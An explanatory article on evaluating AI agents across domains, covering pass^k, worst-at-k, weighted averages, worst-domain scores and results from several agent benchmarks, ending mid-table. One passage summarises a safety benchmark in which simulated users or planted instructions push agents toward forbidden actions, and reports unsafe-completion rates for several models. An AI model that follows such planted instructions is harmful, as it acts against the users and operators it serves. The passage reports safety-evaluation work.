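# Measuring how robust AI agents are across domains: averages, worst-domain scores, variance and grading

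## What does it mean for an AI agent to be robust across domains?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search, files or code. Developers and researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a rule for judging success. Many benchmarks group their tasks into domains, which are fields of work such as medicine, law or technical support. In the simplest sense, an agent is robust across domains if it performs about the same in all of them. Researchers also use "robust" for three other properties, and an agent can have any one of the four without the others.

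### From prompt to grade

A task has a prompt, tools and files that the agent may use, and usually a reference answer, which the test's makers have recorded as correct. A grader (a procedure, program or person) decides whether the agent's answer is correct. Three invented tasks show how this works.

In the medical task, the agent must say which of a patient's medicines she should stop because of her kidney function. The agent opens her record and finds a kidney filtration rate of 24, far below normal, and three medicines: amlodipine, atorvastatin and metformin. It looks up each in a drug reference and finds that patients with a rate below 30 should not take metformin. It answers "metformin", which matches the reference answer, and the grader records a success.

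The legal task comes with a lease and a later amendment. The agent must find the last day on which the tenant can give notice to leave on 31 December. The lease requires 30 days' notice, but the amendment raises this to 60, so the reference answer is 1 November. An agent that opens only the lease answers 1 December, and the grader records a failure even though the arithmetic is right.

In the technical-support task, a customer reports that nothing has printed since the morning. The agent inspects the machine, finds that the print service has stopped, restarts it and sends a test page. A short program then checks whether the agent succeeded by comparing the machine with the final state the task's makers recorded (service running, queue empty). The agent's reply does not affect the result.

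Published benchmarks often combine both kinds of check. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, will settle for whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends in the single correct state, with only the bottle returned, and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass this check and still break a shop rule, for example by issuing the return before the customer has confirmed it.

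### Notation

Suppose that a test has D domains, and that domain d contains n_d tasks. If the agent gets c_d of them right, its domain score is

p_d = c_d / n_d.

An agent that solves 45 of 50 medical tasks has a domain score of 0.90 in medicine. To combine the domain scores into one number, an evaluator gives each domain a weight w_d, with weights of zero or more that sum to one, and computes

w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_D p_D.

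Setting w_d to each domain's share of all tasks gives the task-weighted average, which equals the number of correct answers divided by the number of tasks. Setting every w_d to 1/D gives the domain-weighted average, which counts every domain equally. An evaluator can also set the weights to the share of tasks a user expects from each domain in practice.

### Who decides what a domain is

The makers of a test choose its domains, and another team could divide the same tasks differently. Suppose an agent solves 160 of 200 medical tasks. If medicine is treated as one domain, its score is 0.80. If the tasks are split into ten specialties of 20 each, the agent might have 19 correct in cardiology, 11 in psychiatry and something in between in the others. The domain scores would then range from 0.55 to 0.95, and the lowest would have dropped from 0.80 to 0.55 even though the agent's answers are the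 same.

Real medical tests divide medicine into domains differently. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 medical conversations, covers 26 specialties and is also divided into seven broader areas, from emergency medicine to global health, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, sorted 2,069 questions into 26 hospital departments, and separately into 11 patient groups and five levels of risk. No model came first in every department. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, had weaker safety scores in obstetrics and psychiatry than in some branches of surgery, a difference that a single score for medicine would not show.

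Convenience also affects which domains a test covers. Yao and colleagues chose retail and airline service partly because they could synthesise the data easily and write the rules from common sense, and left medicine, tax and law to later work. Both of their domains belong to customer service, which another test might treat as a single domain. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks.

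### Four properties with one name

The four properties differ in what changes from one measurement to the next.

| Property | What changes | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness across domains | The field of work | Lowest domain score; spread of the domain scores |
| Repeatability | Nothing: the same agent repeats the same task | pass^k; worst-at-k |
| Stability under small changes | The wording of the prompt, or the format and behaviour of the tools | Accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it |
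| Success on cross-domain tasks | The number of fields that one task involves | Success or failure rate on those tasks |

An agent can perform evenly across domains without being repeatable or scoring well. An agent that solves the same 90% of medical tasks and the same 40% of legal tasks on every run is perfectly repeatable but very uneven. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task in every field is even, but nobody can tell in advance whether it will finish a given task. An agent that scores 0.30 in every field is as even as one that scores 0.90 in every field.

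### Repeated runs: pass^k and worst-at-k

Language models choose their words partly at random, and small differences early in a task can change the result. Anthropic therefore runs several attempts, which it calls trials, at each task. Pass@k, a measure from tests of code generation, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where a user can check the attempts and keep the good one. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work such as customer service, where every attempt reaches a customer.

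If an agent attempts a task m times and succeeds s times, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(s, k) / C(m, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(m − s, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator then averages over tasks. With four successes in five attempts, pass^3 is 4/10, or 0.40, while pass@3 is 1, because any three of the five attempts include a success. A simpler estimate raises the observed success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 trials each, contains this version alongside the unbiased one. The simpler estimate is too high on average, and the error shrinks as the number of trials grows. Both formulas in the display also need a clean start for each attempt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states the condition: earlier attempts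 must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If the first attempt has already refunded the customer, the second attempt is a different task.

Pass^k depends on how successes are spread across tasks as well as on how many there are. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass^8 of 50%, while an agent with an even chance on every task has the same average score but a pass^8 of about 0.4%. GPT-4o fell between these extremes on the retail tasks of τ-bench, with a success rate of about 61% on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time.

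The gap between pass@k and pass^k can mislead because it is also zero when an agent fails every attempt. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of one group of 48 tasks, and all three times on 31%. On another group of 18 tasks, both figures were zero. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, therefore adds verdict agreement, the share of cases in which all attempts give the same verdict, right or wrong. High agreement with low accuracy indicates that an agent repeats the same mistakes.

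Pass^k requires each answer to be graded right or wrong. HealthBench gives partial credit, so it measures repeated answers with worst-at-k, the expected score of the worst of k answers to the same prompt. For three answers with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, worst-at-1 is their mean, 0.70. Worst-at-2 is the average of the lower score in each possible pair (0.8, 0.4 and 0.4), which is 0.53, and worst-at-3 is 0.40. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, worst-at-k equals pass^k, because the worst of k answers scores 1 only if all of them do. The "worst" in the name refers to the worst of the repeated answers, not the worst domain.

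The declines can be steep. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports a worst-case drop of a third on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues applied the measure to 60 of their own questions, with ten answers each. DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for k from one to three and about 0.4 at k = 10, while Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B had lost two thirds of their score by k = 10. MedGPT lost about one third and did best throughout, but several of the researchers work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, so this ranking needs independent confirmation. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

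### Tasks that span several domains

A single task can involve more than one domain, as when an agent must take a figure from a finance system and send it out under the rules of a shared workspace. An agent might handle each part well and still fail to combine them. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) tests something close to this, though it measures safety rather than competence. Ten of its 35 scenarios cross domains. In the adversarial runs, a simulated user or a planted instruction pushes the agent towards a forbidden action. A run counts as an unsafe completion if the agent carries out, enables or causes that action.

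All 13 models had their highest rate of unsafe completions in the cross-domain scenarios. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 2% to 5% in single domains and 6% across domains. For GPT-4o it was 18% to 24% in single domains and 26% across them, and for Mistral Large 3 it was 54% to 61% and 64%. The margin over each model's worst single domain is only one to three percentage points. Asif and colleagues also warn that the scenarios and types of attack differed between domains, so crossing domains may not have caused the extra failures. Ten scenarios are also a narrow base for a general claim about cross-domain work.

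### Accuracy and reliability over two years

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the broadest study of repeatability and of stability under small changes. It defines twelve metrics for four dimensions borrowed from engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means that an agent behaves similarly when it repeats a task. Robustness, in the paper's narrower sense, means that accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the request. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. Safety covers how often the agent breaks constraints and how much harm results.

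Two of the metrics show how the researchers tried to separate reliability from accuracy. Outcome consistency for one task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the agent behaved the same way each time. Prompt robustness is accuracy on reworded prompts divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, and so does one that falls from 20% to 18%.

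Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them, such as wrong reference answers. Each model attempted each task five times. In further runs, they used five paraphrases of every prompt, altered tool formats, and injected tool faults with a probability of 20%.

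Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the paper, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but they differed widely in how much worse they did when the request was reworded.

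The tracker's leaderboard has accuracies from 17% to 80% and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges are hard to compare directly because overall reliability is the mean of three dimensions, and one of them, robustness, already lies between 0.84 and 0.99 for every model and so has little room to rise. The lack of progress on GAIA is firmer evidence because the comparison is between new models and their predecessors, though it uses the same composite score. Rabanser and colleagues list further limits. They used two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and a setting that suppresses most randomness in the models that allow it, which may make agents look steadier than they would be in use.

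The study measures how agents perform when tasks are repeated or perturbed, not how evenly they perform across professional fields. Its "cross-domain perspective" refers to the engineering industries from which it drew its four dimensions. GAIA sorts its tasks by difficulty rather than by field, and the 26 airline tasks all involve one kind of customer service, so a model could rank first on the tracker and still be much weaker in law than in medicine.

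## What does an average score hide?

An agent's average score depends on its score in each domain and how much each domain counts. Most leaderboards rank agents by one overall figure, and readers can't recover the domain scores from it. Two agents with the same average can therefore suit very different users, and an agent's average can change when only the test has changed.

### Two averages and a changed task mix

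The task-weighted average counts every task equally, and the domain-weighted average counts every domain equally. If s_d is the share of a test's tasks that come from domain d, the task-weighted average minus the domain-weighted average equals

(s_1 − 1/D) p_1 + (s_2 − 1/D) p_2 + … + (s_D − 1/D) p_D.

Each bracket measures how far a domain's share of the tasks is above or below an equal share, so the brackets sum to zero. The two averages therefore agree if all domains are the same size or if the agent scores the same in all of them. The task-weighted average is higher if the agent tends to do better in larger domains, and lower if it tends to do worse in them.

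Two hypothetical agents take a test with 100 tasks each in medicine, law and technical work. Agent A scores 95%, 90% and 55%. Agent B scores 80% in all three. Both solve 240 of the 300 tasks, so both average 80%, whether the evaluator averages over tasks or over domains.

Now suppose that a company's work is 20% medical, 20% legal and 60% technical. The success rate it can expect from A is

0.20 × 95 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.60 × 55 = 70%,

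while B stays at 80%. A company with little technical work would see the opposite.

| Task mix (medicine / law / technical) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 85% | 80% |
| One third each | 80% | 80% |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 70% | 80% |

If medicine and law split the remaining work equally, A's rate is 92.5 − 37.5t, where t is the technical share. A is the better choice only when t is below one third. Each additional ten percentage points of technical work lowers A's rate by almost four points and leaves B's unchanged.

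A change in the mix of tasks can also lower an agent's average score when the agent has improved in every domain. Suppose a new version of agent A scores 97%, 92% and 60%, an improvement in all three domains, but the test's makers have added technical tasks until the domains make up 20%, 20% and 60% of the test. The task-weighted average falls from 80% to about 74%. This reversal is a form of Simpson's paradox.

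An average also sets only a weak limit on how low the worst domain's score can be. If D domains count equally and their average is M%, the lowest possible score in any one domain is DM − 100(D − 1) percent, or zero if that figure is negative. With an average of 80%, the limit is 40% for three domains and zero for five or more, so an agent tested on five domains could fail every task in one of them.

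Reweighting the domain scores corrects for a different mix of domains, but not for different tasks within a domain. If the test's technical tasks are mostly printer faults and the company's are mostly network failures, A's 55% may be the wrong score to use.

### AGORA: the same kind of task in eight domains

*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the same kind of problem in eight fields of work. The benchmark has 362 questions and eight collections of real workplace documents, such as official reports, statistical yearbooks and spreadsheets. The 9,664 documents are far too long for any of the models to read in full. To answer a question, an agent has to find figures in several files, reconcile their units, dates and terminology, and calculate a single number.

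One finance question asks for the median growth rate of forecast profits in a group of companies. To identify the group, the agent must find a review of the shares that investment funds hold and see which type of company is most heavily represented. It must then keep only the companies whose own research notes have the same date as the review and contain a full series of forecasts. The reference answer is 23.687%.

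All eight models used the same simple harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They could run commands on a computer without internet access, for up to 200 turns and one hour per question. A program compared each final number with the reference answer, ignoring differences in format, so no person or model had to judge it. Graduate researchers attempted 40 of the questions and got 82.5% right, compared with 60.0% for the best model on the same 40. The researchers then worked through the reference reasoning and confirmed all 40 reference answers.

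Five of the models scored between 40% and 60% overall. The table gives their percentages of correct answers.

| Domain | Questions | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture and energy | 71 | 66.2 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| Architecture and property | 29 | 69.0 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |
| Business | 50 | 72.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 42.0 | 34.0 |
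| Education and science | 49 | 59.2 | 49.0 | 34.7 | 38.8 | 46.9 |
| Finance | 39 | 41.0 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 46.2 | 38.5 |
| Health | 34 | 64.7 | 52.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.1 |
| Law | 35 | 51.4 | 62.9 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 31.4 |
| Technology | 55 | 49.1 | 61.8 | 52.7 | 47.3 | 36.4 |
| **Task-weighted average** | 362 | 59.4 | 54.7 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 40.1 |
| **Domain-weighted average** | | 59.1 | 54.7 | 50.1 | 46.8 | 39.7 |

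The two averages differ by less than one point for every model, even though agriculture has more than twice as many questions as architecture. No model does much better in the large domains than in the small ones. Switching from one average to the other would not have revealed the unevenness across domains.

Gemini-3.1-Pro has the highest average and the highest score in five domains, but it comes fourth in finance with 41.0%. GPT-5.5 leads in law and technology but scores only 38.0% in business. A firm whose documents came equally from finance, law and technology could expect 59.5% from GPT-5.5, 53.5% from GLM-5.1, 48.3% from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 47.2% from Gemini-3.1-Pro, which would put the overall leader fourth of five. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since a single question in law or architecture moves a score by about three points.

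The other three models scored between 3% and 11% overall. Their domain scores lie close together, but only because they are all near zero.

Each agent received only the collection that contained its answer, which limits how far these results apply elsewhere. When Guo and colleagues put all the documents into one folder, GPT-5.5's score fell from 54.8% to 38.5% on a subset of 104 questions. In an office where files aren't sorted by field, the score would probably be closer to the lower figure.

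The team also discarded every question that GPT-5.5 and both DeepSeek models all answered correctly, which complicates comparisons between domains. To check whether this disadvantaged those three models, the team gave 102 of the discarded questions to two others. Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 92.2% and GLM-5.1 solved 95.1%, so the questions were easy for strong models in general and the filter probably did little to change the ranking. However, the discarded questions all came from agriculture, architecture, business, education and finance, and none came from health, law or technology. The filter therefore lowered scores in some domains but not others, so a 38% score in business doesn't show that business documents are inherently harder than legal ones.

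### Does the unevenness belong to the domain or to the agent?

An agent may score badly in a domain because its tasks are hard for every agent, or because that agent has a weakness that others lack. Guo and colleagues conclude that which domains are hard in AGORA depends largely on the model. Business is Gemini-3.1-Pro's best domain and GPT-5.5's worst. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is almost nine points behind GPT-5.5 overall but ahead of it in business.

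A rough calculation from the table supports them. Subtracting each model's mean from its eight domain scores gives its strengths and weaknesses, and the sum of their squares across all five models measures the total unevenness. Averaging the strengths and weaknesses in each domain across models isolates the part the models share, which accounts for a little over a quarter of the total. Five models with nothing in common would still produce about 20%, because averaging five unrelated numbers does not cancel them completely. Most of the unevenness in AGORA therefore comes from particular pairings of model and domain or from chance.

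A domain score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model, so it may not hold if either the model or the harness changes. On a subset of 104 questions, 13 from each domain, GPT-5.5 answered five business questions correctly in a simple harness (38.5%, its lowest domain score) and ten in another harness, OpenHands (76.9%, tied for its highest). Its health score did not change. Thirteen questions is a small sample, but the doubling would be hard to explain if GPT-5.5 had a fixed weakness in business. OpenHands lowered the overall score of a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

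*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on scientific research, using 90 tasks built from papers in *Nature*'s family of journals. The agent receives a paper's data and problem but not its method, and has four hours to develop its own without web search. It matches the paper if its result is at least as good as the published one, on average over the task's datasets, and clearly surpasses it if the result is more than 10% better. The team tested twelve models in three commercial coding harnesses and analysed ten of the models in detail.

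| Domain | Tasks | Median match rate, ten agents (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Protein biology | 16 | 37.5 | 56.2 | 50.0 |
| Cellular omics (large-scale measurements of cells) | 31 | 35.5 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| Physical modelling | 13 | 26.9 | 46.2 | 38.5 |
| Molecular design | 11 | 18.2 | 45.5 | 18.2 |
| Biomedical modelling | 14 | 17.9 | 21.4 | 35.7 |

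The ten agents largely agree on which domains are hard. The rank correlation between each agent's order of domains and the median order ranges from 0.71 to 1.00, where 1 means identical orders. Each agent's results contribute to the median order, which raises these correlations somewhat. But the calculation applied to AGORA above also suggests agreement. For all twelve models, the shared part accounts for about 75% of the unevenness, compared with about 8% for unrelated models. Without relational reasoning, which has only five tasks, the shared part is still about 59%.

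The agreement is not complete. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the published result on five of the 11 molecular design tasks, while the median agent matched two. GPT-5.5 trailed Claude Opus 4.7 overall but did better in biomedical modelling.

The order of difficulty also depends on what counts as success. Relational reasoning has the highest match rate, yet none of the twelve models clearly surpassed any paper in that domain. The order also depends on how strong the published methods are, because weaker results are easier to match. A low score in biomedical modelling could mean that the agents are poor at it, that the published methods are very good, or both.

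GPT-5.5's score on NatureBench also depends on how it is averaged. The model clearly surpassed the published result on 14.4% of all tasks, but the mean of its six domain scores is 10.4%. The first figure is higher because the model did best in cellular omics, which supplies more than a third of the tasks.

A plausible reason for the contrast is that AGORA uses the same type of task in every domain, whereas NatureBench's domains differ in their problems, data and methods as well as their subject. This is a guess, because neither benchmark varied these features separately.

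### Why the answer changes what to do

When only some agents are weak in a domain, a user can send that work to a stronger one. In AGORA, giving each domain to its best model would produce 232 correct answers instead of the 215 that Gemini-3.1-Pro gets alone, raising the average from 59.4% to 64.1%. In NatureBench, the same approach would add only two matched tasks to Claude Opus 4.7's 43, raising its score from 47.8% to 50.0%. Both gains are probably overestimates, because the calculation uses the same tasks to choose the models and score them.

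When a domain is hard for every agent, switching agents helps little, and the user has to change something else. *NatureBench* attributed 45.1% of failures to a poor choice of method and 24.4% to a lack of time or computing power. Having a specialist pick the method might reduce the first kind of failure, and a longer time limit might reduce the second. In biomedical modelling, even the best agent matched only five of 14 papers, so a laboratory would need people to do or check most of that work whichever agent it bought.

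If a developer's model scores poorly in a domain where a rival's model does well, the tasks are evidently solvable, and the developer can look for a gap in its own training data or harness. If every model scores poorly, the developer should first check that the tasks are sound and that agents have the time and tools to solve them.

### APEX-Agents: banking, consulting and law

APEX-Agents tests agents on office work in three professions. Mercor, a company that sells AI developers tasks written by professionals, had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers each run a fictional project for five to ten days. The agent works with the e-mails, spreadsheets and documents from a project. For example, it might have to calculate a valuation ratio from a share price in one file and earnings in another. A model checks each answer against a short rubric, and the agent passes a task only if its answer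 meets every criterion.

The original version, described in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, January 2026), had 160 tasks per profession, so the task-weighted and domain-weighted averages are the same. In September, Mercor replaced it with version 1.1, which has 80 tasks per profession. The table gives average pass rates for a single attempt, in percent.

| Model | Version | Average | Banking | Consulting | Law |
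|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 18.3 | 27.3 | 12.3 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 18.4 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 23.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 18.4 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Original | 23.0 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Original | 24.0 | 26.7 | 19.3 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 82.4 | 81.9 | about 89 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 84.2 | 86.9 | 91.9 | about 74 |

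GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are a close real-world example of agents A and B. Their averages differ by a tenth of a point, but GPT-5 led by more than eight points in banking and Gemini 3 Pro led by more than eight in law. Based on these scores, a bank should have chosen GPT-5 and a law firm should have chosen Gemini 3 Pro.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads overall, but Gemini 4 Argon leads in law. Carbon's overall lead is uncertain because both models' overall scores have margins of error of more than four points either way. The figures for the Gemini 4 models are from November 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives the overall scores, and Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* gives the leaders in each profession. The two values marked "about" are calculated from the others, since each profession has the same number of tasks.

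Mercor says the leaderboard's main measure is the average share of rubric criteria met, but the scores for individual professions fit the stricter pass rate. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* gives GPT-6 Astra 73.4% in law by pass rate and 88.9% by criteria met. If scored by criteria met, GPT-6 Astra would have been well ahead of Gemini 4 Argon's 76.7%.

Consulting was the lowest-scoring of the three professions for most of the commercial models in January, but by November its top score, 95.3% from Gemini 4 Neon, was the highest of the three. Better models are one possible reason, but the test also changed. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that they rewrote tasks so that each had one clear answer, replaced the judge, and stopped rewarding agents for giving several answers to a question with only one. Some older models' scores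 fell by more than 20% under the stricter grading, so scores from the two versions are not comparable, either for a single profession or overall.

A score can depend more on the choice of tasks than on the domain they are labelled with. Gemini 4 Argon passes about 77% of the legal tasks in APEX-Agents. It also ranks first on Harvey LAB, but with a score of 27.4%, according to Mercor. Harvey LAB has 1,749 legal tasks across 24 practice areas and grades finished work such as memos and marked-up contracts. Neither figure measures the model's legal ability as a whole, and an average across domains would be very different depending on which one it included.

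### Agents' Last Exam: thirteen domains

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) has the widest coverage, with about 1,500 tasks in 13 domains, taken from projects that professionals had already completed. Scripts rather than model judges score most of the results. About a tenth of the tasks are public. An agent can earn partial credit, and a separate pass rate counts only the tasks with full marks.

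Sun and colleagues averaged each model's scores over several harnesses and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had similar strengths and weaknesses. Both models scored highest in computational mathematics and agriculture, at about 55% to 85%. They scored about 50% to 55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. The researchers suggest that the models' ability differs between fields and that their training contained far more tool use in work close to programming than in other professions, but they did not test either explanation.

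This looks more like the shared difficulty in NatureBench than the pairings in AGORA, but the evidence is thinner. It comes from two models and about 150 public tasks, or roughly a dozen per domain, and the team left transport out of the comparison because it had so few tasks. The tasks also vary widely in difficulty. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. Any agent would score low in a domain with many tasks from the hardest group, whatever the domain's subject.

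Later leaderboards show that a model's average score can change when the test does. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the earlier version's 147 public tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2%. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports that the same models passed 43.4% and 42.6% of the revised version's 122 tasks. The gap between them shrank from 4 points to 0.8, although neither model had changed. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the revised version with 45.9%, or 77.4% with partial credit.

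### Which results describe current models

Newer models have superseded nearly all the models in the domain profiles above. Google has moved from Gemini-3.1-Pro to the Gemini 4 family, and OpenAI from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1. Anthropic has replaced Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 with Fable 5.2. GLM-5.3 has succeeded GLM-5.1, and DeepSeek has replaced the preview models that AGORA used. The APEX-Agents results from January are even older.

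Findings about individual strengths and weaknesses are the most likely to be out of date. Gemini-3.1-Pro did poorly on AGORA's finance questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon now leads Mercor's banking tasks. Because the tests differ, we can't tell from these results whether the weakness is gone, but a buyer should not assume that it persists. Performance has remained uneven through at least one change of models. On the current APEX-Agents leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon still scores about 18 points lower in law than in consulting.

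## What does the worst-domain score tell us, and when does it mislead?

The worst-domain score is the lowest of an agent's domain scores:

p_min = min(p_1, p_2, …, p_D).

The hypothetical agents A and B both average 80%, but A's worst-domain score is 55% and B's is 80%. Unlike an average, the worst-domain score requires no assumption about how a user's work is divided among the domains. But it depends entirely on one domain, and evaluators can change it by redrawing domain boundaries or adding a domain in which every agent does badly.

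### The least favourable task mix

Suppose that a user's tasks come from the tested domains in shares w_1 to w_D, which are zero or more and sum to one. The agent's expected score is the average of its domain scores with these weights. Since no domain score is below p_min,

w_1 p_1 + … + w_D p_D ≥ (w_1 + … + w_D) p_min = p_min.

The two sides are equal when all the tasks come from the lowest-scoring domain, so the worst-domain score is the agent's expected score under the least favourable task mix.

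The worst-domain score gives the user a guaranteed minimum. Agent A will get at least 55% of tasks right on average, whatever the mix of medical, legal and technical work, even if that mix changes from month to month. Most users will get a higher score, since only a company with nothing but technical work would get 55%.

The guarantee covers only mixtures of the tested domains. If the company starts giving agent A accounting tasks, the three scores set no lower limit on its performance on them. For the guarantee to hold, the tasks within each domain must also resemble those in the test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) points out that the usual worst-group methods allow the proportions of groups to vary but treat the contents of each group as fixed. In the paper's experiments, dividing the same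 data differently between training and testing was enough to make leading methods fail on small groups.

Suppose a user's tasks in domain d could lower an agent's score by up to e_d points compared with the test's tasks. The guarantee then falls to the smallest value of p_d − e_d, which may come from a different domain than the lowest test score. If agent A's legal score could drop from 90% to 50% and its other scores held, law would set the guarantee instead of technical work. The guarantee also assumes that the domain scores are exact, but the lowest of several measured scores tends to be too low because of chance.

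### From training method to measure

Machine learning researchers first applied this reasoning to training image and text classifiers. Standard training reduces a classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, averaged over all examples. The classifier may then rely on a shortcut that works for most examples but fails for a small group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) instead trained models to reduce the loss on the group where it was highest. They justified this with the argument above, that the worst mixture of groups puts all its weight on one of them. Other researchers had already proposed the method, called group distributionally robust optimisation, but Sagawa and colleagues showed how to make it work for large neural networks.

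The researchers used three tasks with a known shortcut. In Waterbirds, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. The researchers pasted 95% of the waterbirds in the training set onto water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds onto land, so a model that relies only on the background gets most pictures right but fails on waterbirds over land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model classifies hair as blond or dark, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and sentences with words such as "never" are often contradictions.

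The table gives the percentage of correct test answers after the researchers had tuned both methods.

| Task | Smallest group in training | Standard training: average | Standard training: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4 groups) | 56 of 4,795 | 97.0 | 63.7 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (4 groups) | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.9 | 47.8 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
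| MultiNLI (6 groups) | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Worst-group training raised the lowest score by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by one to four points. To get most of these gains, Sagawa and colleagues also had to stop training early or penalise large weights in the network, so that it could no longer memorise the training examples. With the usual settings, the networks fitted nearly every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the method had almost nothing to correct. Under those settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with or without worst-group training.

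They also trained models on equal numbers of examples from every group, the training equivalent of the domain-weighted average. This worked nearly as well on the two image tasks, but on MultiNLI the worst group scored 64.8%, slightly lower than with standard training. Counting every group equally therefore doesn't ensure a good result in the worst one.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses worst-domain scores in a benchmark of ten datasets from practical problems. In one dataset, models identify how land and buildings are used in satellite images from five regions. One model got 55.3% of the images right in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, and the benchmark scores it on the lower figure. In another, models predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, and each of the 1,334 reviewers in the test set counts as a domain. Average accuracy was 71.9%, and Koh and colleagues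 reported the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, 53.8%, instead of the lowest score, which would have described only one reviewer.

Later results were less encouraging for worst-group training. In WILDS, it beat standard training on only one of the ten datasets, online comments labelled for toxicity, where it raised the lowest score from 56.0% to 70.0%. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested several versions on hospital records, with patients divided by age, sex, and race or ethnicity. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital and readmission. With few exceptions, no method did better for any group than standard training on all the data. Pfohl and colleagues concluded that improving results for particular groups may require more data or less noise in the prediction problem.

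These disappointing results concern how to train a model, not how to measure one. Without scores for the worst group, researchers could not have seen that the training methods had failed.

### AGORA ranked by worst domain

Guo and colleagues report results for AGORA, the test of document work in eight domains, in enough detail to rank the five stronger models by their lowest domain score.

| Model | Domain-weighted average (%) | Worst domain | Score there (%) | Correct answers |
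|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 59.1 | Finance | 41.0 | 16 of 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8 | Education and science | 38.8 | 19 of 49 |
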